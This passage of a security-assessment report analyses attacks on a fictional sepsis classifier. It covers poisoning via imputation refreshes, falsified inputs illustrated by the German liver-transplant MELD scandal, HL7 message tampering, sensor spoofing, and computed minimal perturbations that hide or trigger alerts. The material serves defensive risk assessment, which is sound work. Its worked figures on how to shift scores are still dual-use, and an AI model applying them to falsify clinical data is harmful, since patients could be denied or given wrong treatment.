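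An attacker may need to do even less when an imputation value is refreshed. Without a lactate result, the example patient scores 0.1, just above the logistic regression's cut-off of 0. The alert disappears if the imputation value falls from 2.0 to below about 1.83. If the hospital measures lactate 400 times a month with an average of 2.0, an attacker who adds 44 false results of 0.3 lowers the average to about 1.83 and the score to just below 0. The device then uses that average for every patient without a lactate result, including patients whose records the attacker never touched.

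If the software adjusts the model's numbers automatically, poisoning through use cannot be ruled out. If the manufacturer adjusts them once, on data that someone has reviewed, and then locks them again, the poisoning would have to happen during development, so the assessor must examine that data as carefully as the original training set.

Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) give manufacturers a legal route to repeated changes. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US law on medical devices, to waive this requirement for changes consistent with a plan that FDA has already authorised. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the plan documents which modifications the manufacturer will make and how it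 will assess them. FDA's recommendations for AI devices are in its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). FDA published an initial version on 4 December 2024 and the current one on 18 August 2025, according to Yoo (2025) in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*.

A device with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) stays locked until the manufacturer makes a change under the plan. The assessor can use the plan to identify when poisoning might become possible again. FDA's authorisation covers the listed changes and the method of checking them, but it does not rule out tampering with future training records.

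Predetermined change control plans are optional, and a manufacturer without one can still retrain its model. Espinosa, in *FDA AI Medical Device Guidance*, a page from the security company Blue Goat Cyber, notes that not every retraining or data update requires a new submission. A model may therefore have changed even if its manufacturer has made no new FDA submission. The assessor should ask for the version history and compare the installed files with the released ones.

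The attacks that can be ruled out may also differ between hospitals. FDA recommends that manufacturers account for differences between the versions in use, since an update may not reach every device. Poisoning through use may be impossible at a hospital that runs the original version but possible at one where the same model is recalibrated monthly.

### Law and recommendation

Manufacturers often cite FDA documents to justify an assessment, but these documents differ in legal force. In its cybersecurity guidance, FDA explains that "should" means recommended, not required, and that manufacturers may use another approach if it satisfies the law. The binding duties come from statutes and regulations.

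Section 524B of the same Act is the main US law on the cybersecurity of medical devices. It covers "cyber devices", which are devices that include software validated, installed or authorised by the manufacturer, can connect to the internet, and have technological features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. Keeping a device offline does not by itself take it outside the law, because the condition is that it can connect. The manufacturer must have a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities after release, provide a software bill of materials, and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. Failing to maintain those processes is a prohibited act. Section 524B does not list AI attacks, so an assessor cannot cite it as specifically requiring tests for crafted perturbations.

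Since 29 March 2023, anyone filing one of the main types of premarket submission has had to include this information. A classifier that FDA cleared in 2021 and that has needed no submission since may never have gone through this review. Section 524B also does not cover exempt CDS tools, which are not legally devices. According to Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026), a single marketing claim can change a product's regulatory analysis even if its technology stays the same.

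FDA's Quality Management System Regulation is also binding. Since 2 February 2026 it has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to have documented processes for risk management and software validation. FDA says that meeting those requirements may involve cybersecurity processes. In its February 2026 cybersecurity guidance, the agency recommends how to meet both this regulation and section 524B. It also sets out security objectives, including integrity, authorisation, availability and confidentiality, and says they may apply to AI devices.

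The list of AI attacks that people usually attribute to FDA comes from *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft that FDA issued on 7 January 2025 and marked "Not for Implementation". FDA put the final version on its lower-priority B-list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that FDA made the final version a top priority in its fiscal 2027 list, published on 1 October 2026. The document was still a draft in October 2026, but FDA aims to finalise it within 12 months, so an assessor should check its status before citing it.

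FDA's draft guidance covers classical models. King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* gives FDA's definition of a model, which is essentially a mathematical construct that produces a prediction from new input data. A logistic regression with four inputs fits that definition. The final version might be narrower. According to Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*, FDA had received 48 submissions when the comment period closed, and some commenters asked whether the guidance should cover only advanced types of AI. Espinosa lists locked models as within scope but also writes that "rule-based or deterministic algorithms" are outside it, presumably meaning algorithms that nobody trained on data. A locked classifier is deterministic too, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the draft does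 not apply to it.

Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* lists the draft's seven AI risks, which FDA proposes that manufacturers address in submissions for cyber devices. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* explains several of them. The table sorts all seven for the fictional device.

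| Risk in FDA's draft | Outcome for the fictional device |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Through use: removed by locking. Before release: moved to development |
| Model inversion and stealing | Privacy or property matter; a stolen copy also helps with crafted perturbations |
| Model evasion | Still live, as crafted perturbations |
| Data leakage | Privacy matter, especially for the SVM version, whose file contains patients' measurements |
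| Overfitting | Moved to development; use cannot make fixed parameters more overfitted |
| Model bias | Moved to development if it comes from altered training data; recalibration can reintroduce it |
| Performance drift | Still live; fixed parameters do not prevent patients, equipment or inputs from changing |

A locked model's performance can still drift, but the word "locked" makes drift easy to rule out by mistake. If a laboratory changes its lactate analyser and the new one reads 0.5 mmol/L higher, every score rises by 0.3 although the model is unchanged. An attacker could produce the same effect by altering the analyser's settings, which would count as input falsification. Blue Goat Cyber advises manufacturers to monitor clinical performance for drift and to investigate cybersecurity causes where relevant. This is sensible because a drop in accuracy does not show whether someone caused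 it deliberately.

The seven risks are also an incomplete checklist. They omit loss of service and tampering with the stored model, which both apply to the fictional device. The availability and integrity objectives in FDA's February 2026 guidance cover both, so an assessor needs that guidance as well as the draft. Blue Goat Cyber describes the seven as non-exhaustive examples and says the manufacturer should check whether each applies. The seven also omit prompt injection. Espinosa includes it in his summary of the threats an AI submission should address, but his detailed advice limits it to features based on language models.

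*AAMI CR515:2025* is a consensus report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, a US standards organisation. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes it as detailed guidance on threat modelling for machine-learning medical devices. The report is not law, but it can help an assessor find attacks that the map has missed.

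Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The words "where appropriate" leave room for a manufacturer to exclude an attack if it can justify doing so. For example, the manufacturer of the fictional device could exclude model poisoning in this sense because the device uses no pre-trained components. Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This duty applies to a classifier that retrains itself on clinicians' feedback, but not to a locked one.

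These EU duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. In the Act as adopted in 2024, these products include medical devices that need an outside body to assess their conformity. Under the 2024 text, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A classifier already on the market by then might therefore remain outside Article 15 for years if it stays locked.

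### Writing an exclusion down

FDA gives manufacturers two ways to assess how exploitable a risk is before release. They can assume the worst case and add suitable controls, or they can justify a milder assessment for the device's whole life. An exclusion is the mildest assessment possible, so it needs a particularly clear justification. This one, for the forest version of the fictional device, is unsound:

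> The classifier is a locked random forest. Nobody can poison a locked model, and random forests have no gradient. Adversarial machine-learning attacks therefore do not apply to this device.

This one is sound:

We exclude poisoning through use for version 3.0 of the sepsis classifier as installed at Hospital A. The attack needs a process that turns data received after release into new parameters, calibration constants, cut-offs or imputation values, and version 3.0 has no such process. Two engineers looked for every routine that can write to these values and found only the installer. The values did not change during 30 days of test traffic. We assess poisoning before release in the development risk file, and we still treat changes to the stored files as a possible attack. This exclusion lapses if anyone recalibrates the model, tunes a cut-off, refreshes imputation values, retrains the model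 or uses clinicians' feedback as labels. The product security manager must then repeat the assessment.

The fact that a model is locked and has no gradient does not rule out all adversarial machine-learning attacks. Locking prevents poisoning through use, but the training data may have been false before release. Without a gradient, an attacker loses one method of searching for adversarial perturbations, but the perturbations still exist. Adversarial attacks could also include model extraction, and neither fact is a reason to rule that out.

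The sound statement rules out one attack on one version at one site. It names the access the attacker would need and gives evidence that this access does not exist, so a reviewer could disprove it by finding another routine that writes to the cut-off. The 30 days of test traffic would be weak evidence alone, because a job that refreshes the imputation values every three months might not run in that time. The code review covers that gap if the engineers also checked scheduled jobs on the hospital's server.

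## False patient data at the input

Locking does not protect against input falsification, because a locked classifier computes its score from whatever values it receives. To make the fictional sepsis device alert for a healthy patient, an attacker only has to know that a high lactate is a bad sign, which every nurse knows. In the logistic regression version, a patient who is average on all four inputs scores −1.0. If someone enters a lactate of 6.0 instead of 2.0, the score rises to 1.4 and the device alerts. Any lactate above about 3.7 would trigger the alert, so the attacker does not need to know the weights or the cut-off.

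Hiding an alert is just as easy. If a nurse who is tired of alerts records the example patient's respiratory rate as 16 instead of 25, the score falls from 1.0 to −0.26 and the alert disappears. Where staff count breaths by eye, nobody can check the count afterwards.

An attacker who knows whether raising an input raises or lowers the score can rely on that knowledge against a logistic regression. Against a radial-kernel SVM, it can mislead at extreme values, as with the mistyped lactate of 35, and in a random forest, exaggerating an input beyond its highest split value has no further effect. Plausible false values therefore work on all three models, and staff are also less likely to question them.

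### The German liver transplants

The best-documented falsification of a clinical score took place in German transplant centres. The score was MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which ranks patients waiting for a liver. It is not a machine-learning product, but it is a fixed weighted sum, like the logistic regression. The standard formula uses bilirubin and creatinine in mg/dL and the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots:

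MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43.

A patient with a score of 6 has a 1% chance of dying within three months, and a patient with the maximum score of 40 has a 98% chance, according to the judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice on the main case (BGH, 2017). Eurotransplant, the foundation that allocates organs in eight countries, normally offers a liver to the highest-scoring suitable patient first. It must follow this order even if it knows that a patient further down the list needs the liver more urgently.

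Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so a dialysis patient's measured value makes the kidneys look healthier than they are. To correct for this, if a patient has had two dialysis treatments in the week before the creatinine test, the calculation replaces the measured value with the maximum, 4.0 mg/dL. Otto (2013), in *Regelverstöße in der Transplantationsmedizin*, a talk on the rule violations, gives the example of a patient with a creatinine of 1.2, a bilirubin of 8.5 and an INR of 1.8, whose MELD score is 23 without dialysis and 34 with it. This matches the formula, in which the change in creatinine adds 9.57 × ln(4.0 / 1.2), or about 11.5 points. Falsely reporting dialysis would therefore raise this patient's score by 11 points without changing any laboratory value. An assessor who lists only a device's numerical inputs could miss a field such as dialysis status, which overrides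 one of them.

The surgeon on trial had led liver transplantation at Göttingen's university hospital. The courts found that in six cases in 2010 and 2011 he had caused the hospital to report dialysis that never took place. Prosecutors charged him with eleven counts of attempted manslaughter and three of causing bodily harm resulting in death. DW's *Organ transplant doctor acquitted* (2015) reports that they sought eight years in prison and a permanent ban from practice. The regional court acquitted him in May 2015, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in June 2017.

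The surgeon was acquitted for lack of intent, not because the data were true. For a conviction, he would have had to accept that a patient he pushed down the list might die, although the liver would almost certainly have saved that patient. The trial court found that he had trusted that the first patient he displaced would get another suitable offer in time. It held that he could not have foreseen what would happen to patients further down. The Federal Court of Justice found no decisive legal error in this reasoning and left open whether the allocation rules protect individual patients. Parliament had meanwhile created a specific offence. Since 2013, a doctor who deliberately records or reports a false state of health to favour a patient on the waiting list can face up to two years in prison.

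The trial court found that the surgeon had acted to help his own patients, whose condition was life-threatening, and found no sign of improper payments. A list of possible attackers that included only people motivated by greed, grudges or convenience would have missed him. In a hospital where a classifier's score determines who gets an intensive-care bed, a conscientious doctor has a reason to make a patient look sicker.

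### What the audits found

After the Göttingen case became public in 2012, an audit commission examined all 24 German liver transplant programmes. Otto's table gives the results by centre, for patients transplanted between 2007 and 2012:

| Centre | Patients checked | Patients with rule violations |
|---|---|---|
| Göttingen | 105 | 79 |
| Leipzig | 265 | 76 |
| Munich, Technical University | 135 | 38 |
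| Münster | 67 | 26 |
| The other 20 centres together | 610 | 77 |

The total of 296 of 1,182 patients (25%) includes violations other than falsified data, such as listing a patient with alcohol-related cirrhosis before six months of abstinence. The auditors also checked more files where the first sample looked suspicious, which raises the percentage. DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*, a summary by a German bioethics centre, reports that the commission found signs of "systematic and deliberate misstatements" at the four centres named in the table. At 15 others, it found minor violations without suspicion of deliberate falsification, according to the broadcaster BRF.

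The figures for Leipzig are closer to what an assessor needs. According to a German political text published on FragDenStaat, a freedom-of-information site, data were manipulated for 37 of the 182 patients who received a liver there in 2010 and 2011, about one in five. Medical Xpress' *Transplant scandal prompts German reforms* (2013) reports that the clinic said 38 people had been wrongly registered as dialysis patients between 2010 and 2012.

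Münster rejected the allegations. Part of the dispute was over whether MARS, a blood-filtering treatment for liver failure, counts as dialysis. Universität Münster's *Rechtswissenschaftliches Gutachten zu dem „Kommissionsbericht der Prüfungs- und der Überwachungskommission* (2013), a legal opinion on the audit, discusses this question. If a device has an input called "dialysis" and its manual does not define the word, two hospitals can honestly enter different values for the same patient.

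According to the government's answer in Deutscher Bundestag's *Überprüfung der Transplantationszentren in Deutschland durch die Prüfungskommission* (2014), the auditors had data from Eurotransplant that marked patients whom a centre had reported as needing dialysis despite normal creatinine, as well as changes in laboratory values that moved a MELD score by more than five points. The auditors then looked for dialysis logs and bills, which would not exist if the dialysis had never happened.

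Other falsifications leave less evidence. Otto lists urine added to a blood sample, extra citrate in the tube for the clotting test, another patient's blood, and a drug that slows clotting. In each case, the analyser correctly measures a false sample or one from a manipulated patient, and the hospital's records are consistent with each other. Otto also lists values taken during a temporary deterioration and values combined from different times, which may all be genuine but together misrepresent the patient.

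Small falsifications would have been especially hard to find. Experts told the Göttingen court that differences in INR results between laboratories commonly change the MELD score by three to five points, and sometimes by up to twelve. A false INR that changed the score by four points would be within that normal range and below the auditors' five-point mark. The known cases therefore probably over-represent large changes and entries that someone could check against a bill.

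The harm extended beyond the waiting list. DRZE reports 459 organ donors in Germany in the first half of 2013, compared with 548 to 667 in the same period of earlier years, and says people attribute the decline to the scandal. Bundesärztekammer's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024/2025* describes a duty to inspect every transplant centre at least once every three years, even without suspicion, and reports that the commission completed audits of 58 transplant programmes in the year to November 2025.

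Eurotransplant had to follow the MELD score, whereas doctors can overrule most clinical decision support. A doctor who receives a false sepsis alert, for example, can examine the patient and dismiss it. This check protects less well against a false value that hides an alert, because the doctor then has no alert to question.

### Messages between hospital systems

An attacker who cannot enter data may be able to change them in transit. Many hospitals send orders and results between systems in Health Level Seven (HL7) version 2, a message format. A result message is lines of text with separate fields for the test, the value and the unit. The format's designers assumed a closed network, reliable equipment and no malicious devices, according to the abstract of the HITB conference talk *Is There a Doctor in The House?* The security news site Threatpost reports that the standard itself includes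 no encryption, no check of who sent a message and no authentication. A hospital can add these protections around the messages, so an assessor has to check the actual link.

In August 2018, the physicians Christian Dameff and Jeffrey Tully and the computer scientist Maxwell Bland demonstrated that laboratory results can be changed before they reach the medical record. *How unsecured, obsolete medical record systems and medical devices put patient lives* (UC San Diego, 2018) describes the experiment. The team built a test network of laboratory devices, computers and servers and ran blood and urine tests on it. A computer placed between the laboratory system and the medical record intercepted the results, changed them and passed them on. Bland automated the process so that it could handle large amounts of data.

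The team altered one normal set of blood results to look like diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. A doctor would treat it with an insulin drip, which could put a healthy patient into a coma. A second set was altered to show extremely low potassium. A doctor would treat that with intravenous potassium, which could stop a healthy patient's heart. Both examples require medical knowledge, because the altered results have to look like a real illness.

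The demonstration shows that the record system accepted altered results, but not how often an attacker could reach such a link in a working hospital. The attack was meant to deceive a doctor reading the record, but it could easily be extended to a classifier. Threatpost lists blood-gas machines, which often measure lactate, among the sources of the altered results. If someone used the same method to lower a patient's lactate value and stop the device from raising an alert, doctors who opened the record would see the same false value, so comparing the device's input with the record would not reveal the change.

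An attacker may be able to send false patient data without intercepting anything. *HL7 data interfaces in medical environments*, a blog post from the security company Tripwire, says that HL7 interfaces often share a network segment with ordinary workstations, and that an intruder could send false messages to an interface from any system on that segment. One successful phishing email might be enough to gain that access.

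### Sensors and home devices

Hallajiyan and colleagues describe a typical home system for managing diabetes. A meter measures the patient's glucose, for example every five minutes, and sends each reading to a phone. The phone passes it to a model in the cloud, which predicts an insulin dose. The dose goes to a pump or appears on the phone's screen, where the patient can read it before injecting. Hallajiyan and colleagues list the Bluetooth link, the phone and the connection to the cloud as places where an attacker could alter a reading, and add that electromagnetic interference might disturb the meter.

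Elnawawy and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, used a known weakness in the Bluetooth link between a glucose meter and an app to feed false readings to the app's model. Testing the classifier alone is therefore insufficient, since the false readings came from outside its software. The attack was demonstrated on one system, so it does not establish how common the weakness is.

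Home systems are harder to assess than hospital systems because patients or healthcare providers often put the final system together, and one app may accept several brands of meter. Even a thorough assessment before release covers only the combinations the manufacturer thought of. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of 966 medical products from 117 vendors, which found 993 vulnerabilities, 741 of them in health IT applications. Ready-made attack code was publicly available for 160 of the vulnerabilities. Most of the vulnerabilities may not let anyone falsify a reading.

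A patient can falsify home data without exploiting any technical weakness. Suppose the fictional device ran at home and the example patient, who has a systolic pressure of 90, put the cuff on a partner with a pressure of 130. The cuff would correctly measure and send the partner's pressure. The logistic regression's score would then fall by 1.6, more than enough to prevent the patient's alert.

### Faults at the same point

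Mitra and colleagues also cite a finding that over 80% of adverse-event reports on machine-learning medical devices concerned data acquisition, where the device captured no data or wrong data. The finding appears to come from *More than algorithms* (2023), by Lyell, Wang and colleagues. They classified 266 reports that the FDA received between 2015 and October 2021 and attributed 82% of the events to problems with data input.

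This figure counts faults rather than attacks, although people sometimes quote it in arguments about security. It is also a share of reports, and a wrong value that nobody noticed would have produced no report, so it does not show how often devices receive bad data. It supports the narrower claim that when someone reports a problem with these devices, the cause is usually on the input side. An assessor can use the fault reports for a similar device as a list of ways its data go wrong, and then ask who could cause each one on purpose.

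### One wrong unit in three models

A unit error can be a fault or an attack, and its effect depends heavily on the model. In the earlier example of the missing creatinine conversion, the fictional device reads a normal 1.2 mg/dL as 106 mg/dL.

In the logistic regression, no believable set of other values can offset the extra 65.5 points. An average patient would need a blood pressure of about 1,700 mmHg to fall back below the cut-off.

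In the SVM, even a support vector from a patient with severe kidney failure and a creatinine of 10 mg/dL would be 120 standard deviations away. The similarity would be e^(−7200), which an ordinary computer rounds to zero. Only the constant b remains, so the score is −0.2 for every patient.

The forest treats a creatinine of 106 like any other creatinine above its highest split value, perhaps 4 or 5 mg/dL. Suppose this adds 12 votes to the example patient's 58 and 18 votes to an average patient's 20.

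| Version | Example patient | Average patient |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Score 66.5: alert | Score 64.5: alert |
| Radial-kernel SVM | Score −0.2: no alert | Score −0.2: no alert |
| Random forest | 70 votes: alert | 38 votes: no alert |

Staff would notice the logistic regression's failure quickly, because the device would alert for every patient. They might then switch it off or learn to ignore it, which would also harm patients with sepsis. The SVM's failure is more dangerous because the device would give no alerts, so staff who see only alerts would not notice it. Anyone who looked at the raw scores would see that they were all identical. The forest would give more false alerts than usual, and a hospital might put that down to a run of sicker patients.

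The opposite error lowers the value. If software converts a result that is already in mg/dL, a patient with failing kidneys and a creatinine of 3.6 appears to have a creatinine of 0.04. If the other three inputs are average, the logistic regression's score falls from 0.5 to −1.7 and the alert disappears. The SVM does not fall back to its constant here, because 0.04 is only about 1.4 standard deviations below the mean. Both the SVM and the forest score the patient as someone with very healthy kidneys.

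Both errors produce creatinine values that no adult patient has, so a range check could stop them. A false 3.0 would pass.

### Values that never arrive

A person can also change a result by withholding a true value. The effect depends on whether the device requires that value. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, for example, shows "No Result" if a required input is missing but estimates a missing optional input. Suppose the fictional device requires the respiratory rate, blood pressure and creatinine but replaces a missing lactate with the training mean of 2.0. The device then gives no score if someone withholds the respiratory rate, but if they withhold the lactate, it calculates a score using 2.0 instead of the patient's true value.

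In the logistic regression, replacing a patient's lactate with the mean removes its whole contribution to the score, because the mean lactate contributes zero. The effect is therefore largest for patients with the most abnormal results. A patient with a lactate of 6.5 and otherwise average values has a true score of 1.7. Without the lactate, the score is −1.0 and the device does not alert.

Leaving out a reassuring value has the opposite effect. If the example patient's lactate were 0.8, the score would be −0.62, below the cut-off. Without that result, the score would be 0.1 and the device would alert. A doctor who wants an alert for this patient could get one by not ordering the test.

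The SVM would compare such patients with its support vectors as if their lactate were average, and each tree in the forest would send them down the branch for 2.0 at any lactate split. The omission doesn't affect the forest's output if the true value lies on the same side of every lactate split as 2.0. A device that estimates the lactate from the other inputs limits the damage when those are also abnormal, because the estimate will probably be high.

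Deliberate omission is hard to prove because the record contains no false number and gaps can have many innocent causes. A patient may refuse a blood test, a laboratory may reject a damaged sample, or a busy nurse may enter the vital signs too late for the device to use them. The German auditors could look for the records that a real dialysis session should have left, but there are no such records to look for when nobody ordered a test.

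WithSecure's *HL7Magic* explains that an HL7 message without a required field will not parse correctly at the receiving system. Damage to one identifier can therefore make the device lose every result in that message. Tripwire describes a broader attack, in which someone keeps connections to an interface open until it can no longer serve legitimate connections.

Criminals who want a ransom could stop the service for every patient. Chang and colleagues describe one method, the energy-latency attack, in which crafted inputs make a model compute for longer. This would have little effect on the three models, because a logistic regression does the same few multiplications for every patient, an SVM always compares the patient with the same number of support vectors, and a random forest of 100 trees with six levels needs at most 600 comparisons. An attacker could still overload the server with requests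 or cut off its data.

The harm from a missing result depends on what staff see. If the screen shows "No Result", they know to assess the patient without the device. A device that displays only alerts shows an empty screen both for a patient at low risk and for one whose blood pressure reading never arrived. For each required input, the assessor should therefore record what appears on the screen when that value is missing, and how long it takes to appear.

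## Small crafted changes against logistic regression and support vector machines

A nurse may question a lactate of 6.0 in a patient who looks well. An attacker who knows the model's weights can use a much smaller falsification, which is less likely to be noticed, because the weights show which changes move the score fastest and how much change is enough to alter the classification. For logistic regression and the linear SVM, a simple formula gives the smallest such change, and an assessor can apply it to every patient in a test set. For the radial-kernel SVM, the assessor has to search for that change.

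### The smallest change that reverses a linear model

Let s be a patient's decision score, t the cut-off on the same scale, and w the list of weights for the standardised inputs. If an attacker changes the inputs by δ, the score changes by w · δ, the sum of each input's change multiplied by its weight. To hide an alert, the attacker has to lower the score by s − t.

Suppose no input may move by more than ε standard deviations (SDs). The attacker then does best by moving every input by the full ε in the direction that lowers the score. This lowers it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the alert disappears once ε reaches

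ε = |s − t| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| + |w₄|).

An analyst can also limit the attacker by the straight-line distance between the true and false records, or by the total of all the changes. Each way of measuring size is called a norm, and each has a matching norm for the weights, its dual. The general formula is

smallest change = |s − t| / ‖w‖*,

where ‖w‖* is the size of the weights in the dual norm, or equivalently the largest score change that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, use the same relationship in their proofs. It holds for logistic regression as well as the linear SVM, because the logistic function never changes the order of two scores.

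The example patient has a score of 1.0 and the cut-off is 0, so the distance to cover is 1.0.

| Limit on the attacker | Size of the weights | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any input (L∞) | Sum of absolute weights (L1): 2.9 | 0.345 SD on every input |
| Straight-line distance (L2) | Square root of the sum of squares (L2): 1.48 | 0.676 SD, shared in proportion to the weights |
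| Total of all changes (L1) | Largest absolute weight (L∞): 0.9 | 1.11 SD, all on lactate |

In clinical units, these changes give the following records:

| Input | True value | Lactate only | Equal SDs | In proportion to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.5 | 1.83 | 2.98 | 2.88 |
| Respiratory rate (breaths/min) | 25 | 25 | 23.3 | 23.4 |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 110 | 110 | 116.9 | 117.3 |
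| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.02 |

An attack that changes only lactate must shift it by 1.67 mmol/L, nearly half the true value. Spreading the attack equally over the four inputs reduces the lactate change to 0.52 mmol/L, with changes of 1.7 breaths, 6.9 mmHg and 0.28 mg/dL of creatinine in the other three.

These records land exactly on the cut-off. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper posted online in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues point out that a defender can stop such an attack by adjusting the cut-off slightly. They therefore assume an attacker who lowers the score as far as the limit allows. To lower the example patient's score to −0.5, the attacker must change every input by 1.5 / 2.9 = 0.52 SD.

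Lowering the cut-off makes it harder to hide an alert but easier to trigger a false one. If the device alerted at a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the cut-off on the score would be ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85. Hiding the example patient's alert would then require changing every input by 0.64 SD. But a patient who is average on all four inputs scores −1.0, so an attacker could trigger a false alert for that patient by changing each input by only 0.05 SD, or about 1 mmHg of blood pressure and less than 0.1 mmol/L of lactate.

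A perturbation budget usually sets a different limit for each input. The budget used earlier to search the forest allowed changes of up to 0.3 mmol/L of lactate, 2 breaths, 5 mmHg and 0.1 mg/dL of creatinine. Dividing each limit by the input's SD, multiplying by its absolute weight and adding the results gives a maximum score change of 0.18 + 0.28 + 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.72. The example patient's score therefore cannot fall below 0.28, so no change within this budget can hide the alert. This calculation covers all 1,155 combinations without trying any of them. Only patients whose scores lie within 0.72 of the cut-off are at risk.

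### Comparison with ordinary measurement error

Whether staff would notice a change depends partly on how much the measurement normally varies. If a nurse counts breaths for 15 seconds and multiplies by four, a miscount of one breath produces an error of four breaths per minute, so a change of 1.7 is well within ordinary error. Two cuff blood pressure readings taken a few minutes apart often differ by 7 mmHg.

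Laboratory analysers usually reproduce a blood result to within a few per cent, whereas the attack lowers lactate by 15% and creatinine by 23%. Lactate can change that much within hours during treatment, so a lower value might not look suspicious. Creatinine normally changes more slowly, and doctors commonly treat a rise of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours as a sign of kidney injury. A careful attacker would leave creatinine unchanged and move the other three inputs by 0.42 SD each, or 0.63 mmol/L, 2.1 breaths per minute and 8.3 mmHg.

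These comparisons are rules of thumb. For a real device, the assessor should use the laboratory's quality-control records and repeated readings from the hospital's own monitors.

Crafted changes no larger than ordinary measurement error are much more effective than random errors at altering the score, because random errors partly cancel while crafted changes all push the score the same way. Suppose each input had an independent, normally distributed error with an SD of 0.345 in standardised units. The example patient's score would then vary with an SD of 0.345 × 1.48 = 0.51, and the alert would disappear in about 2.5% of readings. An attacker who moves each input by 0.345 SD reaches the cut-off every time. Testing the device against measurement noise therefore cannot replace an analysis of crafted perturbations.

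### Why many weak inputs help the attacker

The gap between the effects of random and crafted errors grows with the number of inputs. In this example, two linear models are equally sensitive to random error because their weights have the same L2 norm, 0.5, and both score the patient 1.0 above the cut-off.

| | 4 inputs, each with weight 0.25 | 100 inputs, each with weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 5 |
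| Change needed if the attacker moves every input | 1 SD each | 0.2 SD each |
| Change needed if the attacker moves one input | 4 SD | 20 SD |

In the larger model, no single input has much effect on the score, but small changes to a hundred inputs add up. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) derives the same limit on the score change and credits Goodfellow and colleagues with observing in 2015 that attacks on linear networks grow stronger as the sum of the weights' absolute values rises.

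The last row of the table shows the opposite effect for an attacker who can alter only one input. Someone who controls the interface between the laboratory and the record might alter all hundred values, while a nurse might alter three or four. The choice of row should be based on the map of the device.

In *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, Sadria, Layton and Bader (2023) attacked models with many inputs, which identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. One published classifier used a random forest, which has no usable gradient, so they replaced the forest with an SVM. They trained the SVM on 200 cells of each type from a reference map of mouse lung cells and tested it on an independent mouse lung dataset. They then altered the inputs with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every input by the same amount in the direction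 that increases the error. On a linear model, this is the equal-SD attack in the example. The attack significantly reduced the SVM's performance.

Sadria and colleagues give more detailed figures for a neural network tested on 2,700 simulated cells with 1,200 genes. The attack reduced its accuracy from 98.2% to as low as 30%. They chose changes of about 1 to 1.2 scaled units, large enough to harm accuracy but small enough to preserve the overall pattern of the data in a plot. If those units are SDs, the same change on the fictional device would be up to 1.8 mmol/L of lactate and 24 mmHg of blood pressure, far more than measurement error. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about small changes to a device with four inputs.

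### Regularisation as protection

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the training error that the algorithm minimises. L2 regularisation usually penalises the sum of the squared weights. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and tends to set the weights of less useful inputs to exactly zero.

Smaller weights alone give no protection. If the manufacturer halved all four weights and the intercept, the example patient's score would fall to 0.5 and the sum of absolute weights to 1.45. The displayed probability would drop from 0.73 to 0.62, but the smallest equal change to all four inputs that reaches the boundary would still be 0.5 / 1.45 = 0.345 SD. Regularisation can help only if it changes the balance between the weights or moves the boundary relative to the patients.

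Xu and colleagues proved a precise link between regularisation and robustness. They imagined an adversary who shifts the training records, with a limit c on the total of all the shifts, and asked which boundary gives the smallest training loss in the worst case. The loss was the SVM's usual hinge loss, which is zero for a record beyond the margin on the correct side and otherwise equals its shortfall. They showed that the best boundary minimises

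c‖w‖ + the hinge losses on the unaltered records,

which is the formula for a regularised linear SVM. The proof requires that no flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly. At least one record is then on the wrong side, and the adversary can spend the whole budget on it, adding up to c‖w‖ to the loss. Splitting the budget between records cannot add more.

The penalty should match how the adversary's changes are measured. An L2 penalty corresponds to a limit on the straight-line distance, and an L1 penalty to a limit on the largest change to any input. The L1 case agrees with the minimum-change formula, in which the sum of absolute weights determines how far an attacker can move the score by changing every input slightly.

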